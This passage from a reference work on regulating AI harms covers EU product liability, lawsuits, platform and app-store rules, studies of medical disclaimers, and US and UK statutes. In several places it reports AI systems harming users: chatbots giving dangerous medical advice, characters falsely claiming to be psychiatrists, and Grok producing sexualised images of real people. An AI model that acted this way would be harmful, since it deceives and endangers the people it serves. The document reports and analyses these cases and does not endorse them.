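For Garcia's claims, Conway had to decide whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. A substantial modification can count as a new product, so a chatbot that launched earlier may come under the new rules when its developer replaces the model.

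The claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The directive makes the rest easier to prove in three ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
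- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its EU importer or authorised representative, and in some cases another company in the supply chain.

Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms. In the blood-thinner case, a patient in Lyon could ask for the developer's test results on medical questions, and a "not medical advice" notice would not end the claim.

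The developer could still argue that the answer was information rather than a product. The directive's introductory text excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, and in 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. Unlike a newspaper, chatbot software produces the advice itself, so a mistaken answer may well be evidence of a defect in the software, though national courts will have to decide.

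The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the saver who moved a pension on a chatbot's advice or an applicant in Mobley's position. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped some of them by making it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. It would not have created liability without fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claimants must therefore rely on national law and existing EU rules against discrimination.

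### What lawsuits achieve

A successful suit can give injured people money, which most of the regulators in this reference cannot do directly. A suit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which regulators can demand only where they have jurisdiction. Disclosure in private suits is limited too. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company called them trade secrets. Documents that are still confidential when a case settles usually stay confidential.

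The threat of more suits can lead a company to change its product. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI restricted under-18s while families' cases against it were pending. Both companies were also under pressure from the FTC and state officials, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. In the biggest reported concession, OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the state of Florida, rather than a private plaintiff, asked a judge to bar new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters.

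Lawsuits are much worse at preventing a first injury, because most claimants have no case until somebody has been hurt. Courts can make exceptions for urgent threats. In April 2026, after an alleged stalker's former girlfriend sued, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked for about three weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order applied only to his account, whereas a regulator with power over the service might have required OpenAI to look for other stalkers.

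Small losses rarely reach court. The tenant who lost a £900 deposit could spend more than that on a lawyer, and a saver who got the wrong ISA limit may never learn that the chatbot's answer caused the loss. Group claims can make such cases worth bringing, but only if the claimants' losses are similar enough and the company's terms do not rule out a joint suit.

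## Platform rules and company policies

Private companies can restrict an AI service much faster than a court can, and they need no statute. Their rules apply at three levels. The developer of a model publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with it. The service where people use the AI has its own rules, as X does for the Grok account and OpenAI does for the GPT Store, where members of the public can publish customised versions of ChatGPT. At the third level, app stores decide which apps people can easily install on their phones, and payment companies decide which businesses can take cards.

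| Rule | Who writes it | Who detects a breach | Main sanction | What an injured person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The AI developer | The developer, by monitoring use and reading reports | Loss of access to the model | Report the misuse |
| Hosting rules | The service that offers the AI to the public | Its moderators and software, and users who complain | Removing content or accounts, or switching off a feature | Report the content |
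| App store rules | Apple or Google | Reviewers before release; often outsiders afterwards | Rejecting an update or removing the app | Complain to the store |
| Payment rules | Card networks and merchants' banks | The networks and banks | Ending card payments | Complain to the network or bank |

A person who has been harmed can usually complain but cannot force the company to act, because the rules are normally part of a contract between the company and its users or app developers. A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, for example, is not a party to that contract.

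Payment companies can be the most powerful of these private bodies. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within days the site removed millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded.

### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. Those who break the rules may lose access, and can appeal.

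The rule used to be broader. The law firm Baker Donelson quotes the October 2025 version, which banned using OpenAI's services for the "provision" of such advice. Read literally, that ban might have covered the saver who asked a chatbot whether to switch pension funds. The new wording covers only people who offer a tool to others.

Neither version stopped ChatGPT from answering the saver. Baker Donelson explained that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the 2025 change essentially attempted to limit liability. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as one way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift responsibility to users.

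The policy has more effect on companies that build products with OpenAI's models. If the medication app in the blood-thinner example ran on one, with no doctor involved, OpenAI could cut it off whether or not it counted as a medical device. OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes credit decisions without human review, so it could act against a supplier whose lending software used an OpenAI model, even though the NCUA cannot examine that supplier. The rejected borrowers could not force OpenAI to act, and they would probably not know whose model had scored them.

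### Medical chatbots in the GPT Store

OpenAI writes the rules for the GPT Store and runs it, so breaches should be easier to police there than elsewhere. For *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected details of 6,233 medical chatbots from the store in January 2026. They examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's rules on health advice, scams, privacy and illegal activity.

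The researchers judged that 49.8% of the chatbots broke the rules. The rate was 54.3% among the most popular chatbots and 33.6% among the least used, so OpenAI had not succeeded in focusing its enforcement on those with the most users.

The overall figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the rules. They found OpenAI's policy vague on points such as whether a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable, and wrote more detailed criteria themselves. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini about 90% of the time, but they applied the same criteria. The test checked only how the chatbots presented themselves, not whether their answers broke the rules.

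### Character.AI's limits on under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit these chats to two hours a day, lowering the limit over time, and it would introduce a new age-checking system, Fortune (2025) reported. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The change affected about 10% of its users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

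The lawsuits that preceded the limit were American, but the limit also applied in Australia, according to a guide from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator.

An age limit only works if the company knows who is under 18. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks the day after the announcement. Before the ban, Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* tested the company's restrictions with accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17. Those accounts could not open certain characters, but an adult account could, and a child can claim to be an adult. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, makes the same point about the period when the company was preparing the ban. No outsider appears to have published a test of the new checks.

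### X's restrictions on Grok

X first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026, it blocked all X users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). DW reported that X also blocked users from generating such pictures from scratch, but only in places where they are illegal, so its rule on generating images was only as strict as local law.

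The announcement did not mention Grok's own website. The next day, Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in pictures. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, said he could still produce realistic nudity on the Grok website.

X later added a setting that lets people stop Grok from editing photos they upload. According to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, the setting blocks only requests made by tagging Grok in a reply. The article describes the January limits as a "partial success at best".

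Apple had power over the standalone Grok app that Ofcom lacked, because it could remove the app from its App Store. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter from Apple to three US senators, which NBC News obtained. Apple had privately threatened in January to remove the app, rejected xAI's first update and accepted a later one. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. Apple could not remove the Grok website, which people can open in a browser.

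### Nudify apps in the app stores

Google's store rules ban apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published on 27 January 2026, tested whether the companies enforced these rules. The group searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", added apps from a list shared by CNBC, and tried them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman naked or nearly so, and 38 of these apps were in both stores.

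People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, but that total overstates the problem because many of them are general photo or video editors with innocent uses. One of the apps, DreamFace, turned a picture of a clothed woman in a café into a video of her dancing topless. Apple's store rated the app suitable for children as young as nine.

Apple then told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. When the group searched again in April, it found 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40% of them could undress women. The stores' advertisements and search suggestions led users to some of these apps, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Indicator reported in June that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown had tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores by hand and found that 109 could make nude images of people without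 their consent.

The three tests show that Apple and Google missed many breaches that outsiders found with simple searches and free features. Because the tests used different samples, they do not show whether the number of such apps rose or fell. A face-swapping app looks harmless until somebody gives it a nude picture, which partly excuses the companies, but a reviewer could try that before approving the app.

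### How often chatbots attach medical disclaimers

Disclaimers are one of the few safeguards that outsiders can easily count. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

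The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Even that model added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers to questions about drug safety and interactions, like the one the patient on a blood thinner asked.

Advice to see a doctor has remained common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended consulting a professional. Models may give such advice less often when asked about medical images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on back pain in November 2025, counting advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Disclaimers appeared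 in 82.8% of 250 answers to written questions but in only 28% of 50 answers about medical images. The image test used five cases, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

The largest and most recent study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers mental health. It used 19 case descriptions, each written in three voices (a clinician, a relative and the person affected), and put five questions about each version to 41 models, three times. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The recommendation appeared in 95% of answers to prompts written as the person affected or a relative, and in 66% of answers to prompts written as a clinician.

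When the user was the person affected, the newest models gave disclaimers at different rates: GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1%, Claude Fable 5 in 2% and Grok 4.6 in 40%. All four recommended a professional at least 93% of the time. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the 2025 study, so the decline has not continued at every company, though the two studies asked different questions.

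Both studies sent questions through the developers' programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, which may add their own warnings. Flathers and colleagues also used software to classify the answers. In a sample that people checked, the software found a recommendation to see a professional in 85% of answers, while the human coders found one in 74%, so the overall rate of such recommendations may be too high.

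The same study shows that the rule on licensed advice does little to restrain the models themselves. When people described their own binge eating and asked about medication, 79% of answers recommended lisdexamfetamine, a prescription drug. Few answers to patients and relatives gave a dose, and most that mentioned the drug also mentioned a prescriber. Advice to see a doctor probably helps these patients more than a disclaimer, because it tells them what to do next.

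### When a broken promise is deception

A company does not have to publish a safety policy, but the FTC or a state attorney general can treat a false one as a misleading claim. The FTC has long used this reasoning in privacy cases. In 2014, Snapchat settled charges that it had promised users their messages would disappear even though recipients could easily save them.

Suppose a companion app's website promises, "We check every user's age, and nobody under 18 can chat with our characters." A mother reads this and decides not to block the app on her 15-year-old son's phone. But the app only asks for a date of birth, and he enters a false one. The company's claim about its own conduct is false, a reasonable parent would believe it, and it affected the mother's decision, so the case meets the FTC's test for deception. The FTC would not have to prove that the chats hurt her son.

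The case would be weaker if the website had said only, "You must be 18 to use this app." That is a rule for users, and the company could argue that it never promised to check their ages. Much of OpenAI's policy consists of such rules. The clause on licensed advice tells customers what they may not build, but does not promise that ChatGPT will refuse to give it. However, OpenAI also writes that it monitors and enforces its policies, which is a claim about its own conduct that a regulator could check against its records.

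App stores could face the same kind of claim. In May 2026 EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 organisations in asking state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over nudify apps. The attorneys general could argue that the companies misled phone owners by advertising their stores as safe while allowing apps that their own rules ban.

An order against Apple might help parents who trusted its age ratings, but not the women in the pictures, because Apple had promised them nothing. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague policy is harder to break.

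### What private rules can and cannot replace

The main argument for relying on platforms is that they can act quickly. X announced its block on the Grok account nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, whereas Ofcom's investigation was still open in December. A platform can also apply one rule in every country where it operates. Apple could threaten to remove Grok without first deciding whether it was a search service or a user-to-user service.

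However, the companies rarely acted on their own. Character.AI changed its service after lawsuits and regulators' questions, and Apple and Google removed nudify apps after campaigners gave them a list of the apps. If regulators had no powers and journalists stopped investigating, companies would have much less reason to enforce their rules.

Platforms also have a financial reason not to enforce their rules. Apple and Google take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, and the apps in the January test had earned $117 million in total. X and Grok belonged to the same corporate group, so the group that enforced X's rules also sold subscriptions to the tool that broke them.

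A company can reverse its own rules at any time. OpenAI did not need permission to narrow its clause on licensed advice, and a buyer of Character.AI could drop its age limit. Appeal rights are also one-sided. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they lose access, but someone who complains about an app has no similar right if the app store decides to keep it. If a regulator rejected the complaint, that person could ask a court to review whether the regulator had acted lawfully.

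Platform rules also apply only on the platform itself. Someone who can no longer find a nudify app in an app store can look for a website, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company monitors its use. The companies with the most careful rules may not be the ones causing the harm, as Spotlight PA's test of doctor characters suggested.

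## New statutes: the main designs compared

A company cannot withdraw a statute as it can its own rules. A legislature can also give a regulator new powers, which neither a platform nor a private lawsuit can do. Legislatures in the United States and Britain have tried five designs: banning false claims by AI, banning the AI service itself, letting a minister widen an old statute, giving injured users a right to sue, and making a named company responsible for what a machine does.

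### California's ban on false titles (AB 489)

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use titles that imply they have a licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or "functionality". "Functionality" is the more important term because it covers what a chatbot writes in a conversation. The law also bans any wording that implies a licensed human is giving the AI's advice.

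The licensing board for the relevant profession enforces the law and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so an AI character that tells a thousand users it is a psychologist results in at least a thousand violations.

California's law would have made Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI much easier. Pennsylvania's medical board has to persuade a judge that a company breaks the law when one of its characters claims to be a psychiatrist. A Californian board has to show only that the system used the title in a way that implied a licence, not that the chatbot practised medicine or that anybody was harmed.

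Companies barely opposed the bill. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 489* (2025) records a 79–0 Assembly vote and no registered opposition. Supporters included Hippocratic AI, which makes AI for health care. The bill affected the big developers little, because their chatbots rarely claim to hold a licence. Most licensing boards expected to handle the extra work with their existing resources.

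The law's early results are limited. In August 2026, seven months after it took effect, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that anyone could find a chatbot character called "Psychologist" within a few clicks, which seems to be what the law forbids. The same month, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) gave three examples of the few AI complaints the board had received in the past year. The board licenses therapists and social workers, and all three examples were about human therapists, such as one who pasted a client's details into an AI tool.

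No licensing board appears to have brought a public case under AB 489, but one may be coming. Rohit Chopra, who heads the state agency responsible for the boards, said in November that there was "no AI exception" to licensing rules and that the agency was considering court action. He named no company, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

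A board could also give up part of the new power by reading it too narrowly. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* says the Board will examine chatbots and respond with cease-and-desist letters, citations or formal discipline. But its section on implementation describes a violation as one by a person or entity "regulated by the Board". The statute has no such limit, and the Board does not regulate chatbot companies in the ordinary sense. If the Board followed this wording, it would enforce the law only against people it could already discipline.

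AB 489 does not cover a chatbot that says "I'm not a doctor" and then diagnoses bipolar disorder and recommends a dose. Some states have tried to close this gap by banning the service.

### State bans on AI therapy

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The Act bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

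Nevada's law took effect a month earlier. It bars companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do work that would need a mental health licence if a person did it, and from claiming that a system can do such work. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

Under either law, the state can act against a therapy app even if the app is openly presented as software. But the state has to prove more than a Californian board does, because it must show that the product offers therapy.

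That leaves the companies room to change their descriptions. The widower's companion app probably falls outside Nevada's ban because it is not specifically programmed as a therapist, even though it talks to him about his wife's death every night. Illinois defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" someone's mental health, but the app's maker would rely on the state's exemption for publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

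The therapy app Ash responded to the Illinois law by no longer accepting users in the state, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. Another app, Earkick, responded by changing its chatbot's description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". The new label protects people who would have mistaken the app for a counsellor, but the conversations may be the same as before. Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have announced a fine.

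Ruder counted seven states with bans by November 2026, but the laws are not all the same type. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Tennessee, which is on Ruder's list, prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. That is closer to AB 489 than to the Illinois ban. Idaho, which is not on the list, passed a similar law in the same week. Utah lets mental health chatbots operate if they make certain disclosures.

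*Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the Illinois law keeps out the people best able to make these tools safer. An unlicensed life coach may guide a client through a chatbot session, but a psychologist may not, even to test the tool. A psychologist also could not prescribe a chatbot for practising social skills between appointments, even under close supervision.

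The comparison with life coaches is partly unfair. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, but not life coaches, and a coach who offered to treat depression would also break the law. The point about supervised use is much stronger. A patient who can't use a chatbot with a psychologist's help can still use one alone, and nobody will notice if it gives bad advice.

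California tried to meet this objection in SB 903. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said that licensed professionals could use AI as a tool but that it "cannot be the professional itself", according to his office. The bill would have let an AI system talk directly with patients if the FDA had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. Almost no system could have qualified at the time, since the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, but the exception would have given companies a route to the market that Illinois does not offer.

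The bill also gave power to the "appropriate" licensing board, as AB 489 does, and it may be unclear which board that is. If a chatbot provides therapy without claiming a particular profession, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences could not tell whether the case belonged to it, the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology or the Board of Registered Nursing, and each might wait for another to act. Illinois avoids this because one department enforces its ban. The problem is smaller under AB 489 because a false title usually identifies the profession, although "therapist" does not.

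SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). He signed a different health bill, AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider keeps independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. AB 1979 applies to organisations that California already regulated, so it does not cover companion apps.

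### Britain's power to widen the Online Safety Act

The British government asked Parliament for a delegated power, which lets a minister write the new rules later, instead of putting them in a statute straight away. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted this power into the Online Safety Act as section 216A.

A minister may now amend any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit "priority offences", the crimes the Act treats as most serious, such as terrorism and child abuse. AI services include any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that content is. Ministers can give Ofcom the same powers over these services as it has over social networks, including the power to fine them.

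The power began as a response to Ofcom's decision on Grok, and its history shows how long this design takes:

- **3 February 2026:** Ofcom announces that it cannot investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images.
- **16 February:** The government promises to bring chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) records.
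- **2 March:** Ministers publish their reasons for adding the power to the Crime and Policing Bill, which is already in its late stages in the House of Lords.
- **29 April:** The bill becomes law, and the power takes effect at once.
- **8 December:** The government opens a seven-week consultation on how to use the power.
- **31 December:** By this date a minister must report to Parliament on progress, unless the draft regulations are ready.
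- **26 January 2027:** The consultation closes.
- **Later in 2027:** The government plans to put regulations before Parliament, and both Houses must approve them.

Parliament granted the power within three months of Ofcom's statement. The government then took more than seven months to open a consultation on how to use it, although in February it had spoken of acting "within months". When the consultation closes, almost a year after the statement, Ofcom will have no more power over illegal images made in the Grok app than it had at the start.

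Further delay is likely after the regulations pass, because Ofcom may have to write codes of practice for the new services. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but Ofcom could not enforce the Act's duties on illegal content until March 2025. A similar interval would delay the first possible fine for a standalone chatbot until 2028.

According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation is about how to close the gap rather than whether to, and it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) adds that it covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies would have to assess how likely their services are to generate illegal material and reduce that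 risk.

#### How much power ministers should have

Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex who advises the Online Safety Act Network, objects that the power is too broad. She said the government's proposals amounted to adding "a third of the Online Safety Act" through regulations (Yan 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). Lawyers call such a provision a Henry VIII clause because it lets ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament. Parliament can accept or reject the regulations but cannot amend them.

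In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the UK government replied mainly that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties and did not want to wait for another suitable bill. It also argued that the power was limited. The criminologist Elena Martellozzo likewise told Yan that the amendments were tied to specific harms and were not necessarily a "blank cheque".

Section 216A gives some support to both sides. Ministers can amend almost any part of the Act, including its definitions and enforcement rules, but only to deal with illegal content and crime. They cannot change the Act's definition of harm, and if they regulate foreign services, they must keep the requirement of a link with the UK.

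Woods's other criticism is that these limits will make the result a "partial solution". The power had to fit into a bill about crime, but many of the problems with chatbots, such as addiction and damage to mental health, involve no crime. Under section 216A, ministers could make xAI assess and reduce the risk that the Grok app produces illegal images. They could not use the section against the website character that tells a six-year-old how to strike a match, or the chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner. Woods's two objections are compatible because ministers have great freedom to rewrite the Act, but only for a narrow set of harms.

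Even for crimes, the regulations will need careful drafting. Encouraging suicide is an offence only if the person intends to encourage it, and a language model has no intention that a court would recognise. The Online Safety Act requires services to consider the person who may be assumed to control a bot, but it is possible that neither the developer nor the user of a chatbot wanted the message. Ministers can solve this by using section 216A to amend any provision that mentions a bot or automated tool.

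#### Whether the new rules will be too complex

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, doubts that the Online Safety Act can simply be extended to chatbots, because its rules were designed for social media and search. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, he predicts that chatbots will need their own rules, which would further complicate an already complicated statute. He would prefer laws that state an objective and let companies decide how to meet it.

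The government accepts half of this, since its memorandum also calls for tailored duties. The argument for broad objectives is less convincing given what has happened under the Act so far. Woods told the House of Lords in November that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as age checks and systems for taking content down. She had wrongly assumed that the regulator would go further without "an explicit steer", according to an uncorrected transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). If Ofcom does little beyond what the Act spells out, a short law that only stated an objective might achieve less than Fava hopes.

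At the same hearing, the former minister Damian Collins disputed Ofcom's view that platforms have no duty to search proactively for illegal content. The new regulations could settle whether chatbot developers have this duty. A developer is better placed to do this than a social network, because its own model writes the replies and it can check them before sending them. But checking what users write would be much more intrusive, because it would mean monitoring private conversations.

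### California's duties for companion chatbots (SB 243)

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives users the power to enforce it. It applies to companies that operate companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing these minors sexually explicit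 images. From July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone who suffers an injury because of a breach can sue for an injunction, legal costs and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum makes small cases more worthwhile. The duty is also clearer than in a negligence case, where a court has to decide what a careful company would have done.

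Suppose a 15-year-old boy talks to a companion app for five hours and never gets a reminder. The company's records would show the breach, but his family must also show that he was injured and that the missing reminder caused the injury. He might have ignored a reminder anyway. If he had entered a false date of birth, the company could also argue that it did not know he was a minor. The law therefore gives the company little reason to find out whether its users are minors.

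No judgment under SB 243 appears to be public. The families who sued OpenAI and Character.AI over deaths before 2026 had to rely mainly on older law.

In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stronger bill, the LEAD Act, on the same day, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*. He feared the LEAD Act's broad restrictions might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Critics also said it would have required chatbots to be factually accurate, making regulators the judges of truth, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The children's group Common Sense Media told StateScoop (*Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*) that the vetoed bill could have saved lives.

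The veto left California with duties that are easy to check but modest. A companion app can comply with all of them and still encourage a lonely teenager to talk to it all night.

### Tickets for driverless cars (AB 1777)

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver.

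The officers saw plainly illegal conduct but had no one to charge, because California's rules on moving violations assumed a human driver. Parking tickets had never caused this problem because they go to the vehicle's owner. Waymo received 589 of them in San Francisco in 2024.

California's legislature passed a remedy, AB 1777, in 2024, but it did not take effect until July 2026. Police can now issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its cars breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The officer has to identify only the violation and the car, not a driver at fault.

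Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no set fine. The manufacturer has to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars and can restrict a company's fleet on the basis of a pattern of notices. Suspending a permit can be a stronger sanction than any traffic fine. The DMV suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise had to stop its driverless service in the state. AB 1777 has been in force for only a few months, so there is little public evidence of how police use it.

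Critics of the law can fairly object that a human driver pays a fine for an illegal U-turn while a company may pay nothing. But a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to Waymo, whereas a record of repeated violations could limit where it operates if the DMV acts on the notices.

The same design is harder to apply to chatbots. Every driverless car on Californian roads has a manufacturer with a permit, but a chatbot may involve a model developer, an app company and a user who wrote the character. AB 489 covers both developers and deployers, so neither can escape responsibility merely by blaming the other. But if a user runs an open-weight model at home, there is still nobody a regulator can easily pursue.

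Britain has also made companies criminally liable for more of what their managers do. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes a company guilty of an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. If a senior manager of a nudification service committed a crime in running it, prosecutors could also charge the company. They would still have to prove the manager's guilt, and the rule does not apply if all the conduct took place abroad and would not be a crime by the company itself.

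### The designs side by side

| Law | Who gains power | What they must prove | Speed | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 489 (California) | Health licensing boards | The AI used a title or wording that implied a licence | In force under three months after signing | Diagnosis or therapy without a false claim |
| Therapy bans (Illinois, Nevada) | State departments | The product offers or claims to offer therapy | In force within about a month of signing | Apps sold as self-care, and general-purpose chatbots |
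| Section 216A (UK) | Ministers now, Ofcom later | Under the planned rules, that a provider failed to assess or reduce the risk of illegal content | Power within three months, regulations due in 2027 | Harmful content that is legal |
| SB 243 (California) | Injured users | A breach of a listed duty that caused an injury | In force under three months after signing | Breaches without injury, and minors the company does not know about |
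| AB 1777 (California) | Police, and through them the DMV | A traffic violation by a car driving itself | In force 21 months after signing | AI services without a permit holder |

The quickest laws regulate something narrow that legislators could describe without much research, such as a title or a type of service. Britain's design should eventually cover far more services than AB 489 does, but it has not yet required any company to change anything.

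The American chatbot laws were passed quickly, but in the eleven to seventeen months they have been in force, they have apparently not led to a public fine or judgment. Companies such as Earkick changed their behaviour anyway, which may be the laws' main effect so far.

### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Four of the five designs are state laws, which Congress could displace through pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The First Amendment also limits what a state may forbid a chatbot to write, but pre-emption could remove whole statutes at once.

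Congress has so far declined to block state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on it from a budget bill. Supporters of a freeze then failed to get one into that year's defence bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would replace state rules with a national standard.

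An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, which is difficult where Congress has passed no law on the subject. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general pre-emption law, and states were still legislating. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than twenty AI-related bills around the end of September, by Reed Smith's count.

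If Congress pre-empted state AI laws, some designs would be more exposed than others. Trump's order told officials to exempt child safety from the pre-emption law they proposed, so the parts of SB 243 about minors would probably be protected. The order also asked the FTC to explain when state laws that force AI to alter truthful answers amount to requiring deception. That theory would be hard to use against AB 489, which forbids only false claims. It would be easier to use against the therapy bans, because Illinois would ban a therapy app even if its advice were accurate.

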